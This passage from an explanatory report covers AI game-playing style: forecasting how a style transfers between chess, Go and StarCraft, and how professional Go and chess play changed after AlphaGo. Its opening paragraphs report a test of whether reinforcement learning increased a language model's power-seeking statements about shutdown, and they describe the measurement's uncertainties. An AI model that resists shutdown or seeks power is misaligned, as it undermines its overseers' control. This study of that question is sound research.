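The reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers to problems that a program could check, such as those in mathematics and coding. The rate ended below its starting point, but it should have kept rising if optimising for success always encouraged instrumental goals. Most of the early rise came before reinforcement learning began, and with only 76 tasks, the further rise to 46.1 per cent is within the margin of error.

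The final drop is better supported but still uncertain. A second judge agreed with the first on only 69 per cent of responses on average, and on 55 per cent at step 200. The test also cut off every response at 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), which could have lowered the final rate if later versions reasoned for longer. And what a model writes about shutdown in a test may differ from what it would do. Still, the result doesn't support a simple rule that more optimisation means more power-seeking.

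### Forecasting play in a new domain

A club player can't predict a strong engine's next move but can be almost certain that the engine will win. A prediction based on style would be less precise than naming the next move but more informative than naming the winner. For example, someone might predict that a system that restricts its opponents in chess will also do so in StarCraft.

Suppose a system's standardised score for mobility denied is 1.8 in chess. A forecaster shouldn't simply predict 1.8 for StarCraft, because part of such a high score is probably luck and part is specific to chess. If scores in both games average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and ρ is the correlation between them, the best straight-line forecast is

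predicted score = ρ × 1.8

With a correlation of 0.3, the forecast is 0.54. Such forecasts would reduce the average squared error by only ρ², or 9 per cent, compared with always predicting 0. Estimating ρ would also require many players who play both games, and language models are the obvious candidates.

Forecasters could instead give probabilities and grade them with the *Brier score*, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who says there is an 80 per cent chance that the system will restrict its opponents more than average scores 0.04 if it does and 0.64 if it doesn't. Saying 50 per cent always scores 0.25, so a forecaster who always says 80 per cent must be right more than 65 per cent of the time to do better on average.

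The fairest way to test whether a system's style in one game helps predict its play in another is to compare two forecasters. Both know the new game's rules and the system's strength, but only one knows its style in the old game. If strong players usually restrict their opponents, both forecasters will predict that the system will too, so that prediction doesn't show that knowing its style helps.

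Cerioli and colleagues applied a measure of tension to Go and found that it falls with skill, whereas in chess it rises. In Go, tension drops below the level of random play at around 10 kyu, a modest amateur rank, and among the strongest amateurs it approaches the level of modern professionals. Someone who knew only the chess result might reasonably give an 80 per cent chance that tension rises with skill in Go too, and that forecast would be wrong, scoring 0.64.

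Cerioli and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the pieces. A chess piece can move and be useful elsewhere, whereas a Go stone stays where a player puts it. A forecast about a new game is therefore safer when the forecaster can explain why the tendency should appear there.

### How human play changed after AlphaGo

Whatever its cause, an AI's style can spread to people who study its games. Professional Go has the best records of this.

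Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. For each move, KataGo estimated the chance of winning after the human's move and after its own choice. The quality of the human move is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's move would win 55 per cent of the time and the human's 52 per cent, the quality is 97.

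The quality of human players' moves in Go changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier in the game. Before these programs appeared, the first new move in a game was on average 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards the gap was about 0.09 points, and other moves had improved by 0.60 points.

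Memorising the programs' moves cannot explain all of the improvement. The roughly 60 per cent of human moves in the whole data set that did not match KataGo's choice also improved, as did moves 21 to 50, by which point nearly every game has reached a position the players have never seen. However, using KataGo to judge moves is a drawback when studying style, because a player who adopted one of its mistaken preferences would also appear to improve. Shin and colleagues leave open how players' styles changed.

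Access to the programs seems to have helped Go players improve. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) treats October 2017 as a turning point because open-source programs then let players see what an AI would do in all kinds of positions, not just in AlphaGo's games. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a natural experiment in South Korea, where Go players serving in the army had no access to such programs. Their play did not improve significantly, while their peers' play did.

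#### Did people adopt the AIs' style?

Human Go players have increasingly chosen the same moves as AI programs. *PGD* (2022), which introduces a large collection of professional games, finds that agreement with an AI's preferred moves grew strongly after 2016, especially in the first 50 moves. But the trend began before AlphaGo. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* cites an analysis of 300 years of games in which human moves increasingly matched those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, with a steep increase since 2017. Players in earlier centuries could not have copied the program, so their growing agreement with it fits the idea that skilled players converge. The jump since 2017 looks more like copying.

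Beheim found a smaller effect in 118,348 human games from 1600 to 2024. The mix of opening moves changed abruptly in 2018, but within a few years the rate of change had returned to its level before AlphaGo, and no new family of openings had appeared. This doesn't contradict Shin and colleagues, because Beheim's main measure uses only the first two moves of each game. Eight combinations of those moves account for 90 per cent of all games, so players could change their style a great deal later in the game without affecting this measure.

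The variety of openings had already reached its lowest point in 2012. Beheim links the decline to a change from many small communities of players to a few large ones. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) concludes that anyone who blames AI for more uniform play has to separate AI's effect from that of the networks through which people share information.

Tension in professional games was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, rose after 2008, and peaked between 2016 and 2019. Cerioli and colleagues point out that the rise began around the time of early tree-search programs such as Crazy Stone, and they argue that general improvement can't explain it, because better players usually create less tension. On simpler measures, though, professionals moved away from the programs that compete in computer tournaments. Those programs play further from the previous move and closer to the edge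 of the board than people do, while modern professionals play slightly closer to the previous move and slightly further from the edge than their predecessors did. Whether humans have become more like AIs therefore depends on the measure and on which AIs they are compared with.

Top chess players may have changed their style without clearly playing better. Bilalić and colleagues studied 11.6 million moves by elite players and found that the neural-network engines of the late 2010s had not yet significantly affected the quality of the best players' moves. Yet Magnus Carlsen said in 2019 that AlphaZero's influence had made him "a very different player in terms of style". That is one player's view of himself, but we would expect it if he had replaced some good moves with equally good ones.

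Ordinary chess players may be becoming more alike. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) found less variety in openings on an online chess platform as players gained experience with AI analysis. To isolate the effect, it compared the days just before and after the platform changed its AI feedback, using unrelated platform changes as a control.

### Why copying makes comparisons harder

The usual way to show that an AI has a distinctive style is to compare it with human players. If those players have copied the AI, its score changes even though its play does not. Suppose AlphaZero advances a rook's pawn early in 8 of every 20 games:

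| Human players | Average per 20 games | Standard deviation | AlphaZero's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before copying | 4 | 2 | 2.0 |
| After moving halfway towards AlphaZero | 6 | 2 | 1.0 |
| After also becoming more alike | 6 | 1 | 2.0 |

In the second row, AlphaZero looks only half as unusual as before. In the third row, the humans have also become more uniform, so AlphaZero's score returns to its original value and no longer shows that they copied it.

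If chess and Go professionals both study programs based on AlphaZero's method, they may pick up the same tendencies. Human players would then look alike across the two games, and a pair of AIs would no longer stand out compared with them, even if the AIs were the source of the resemblance. Teaching AlphaZero's concepts directly to grandmasters, as Schut and colleagues did, would make such comparisons even less reliable if it became common.

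Researchers could limit the human games to those played before the AIs appeared, which means before March 2016 for Go and December 2017 for chess. But even these players had trained with older programs, and the Go players were also weaker than today's professionals, which makes them harder to match with an AI of similar strength. The Korean Go players who had no access to AI during their army service are a useful alternative, because they can be compared with players of the same period who did have access. But such groups are small, and chess and StarCraft have no obvious equivalent.
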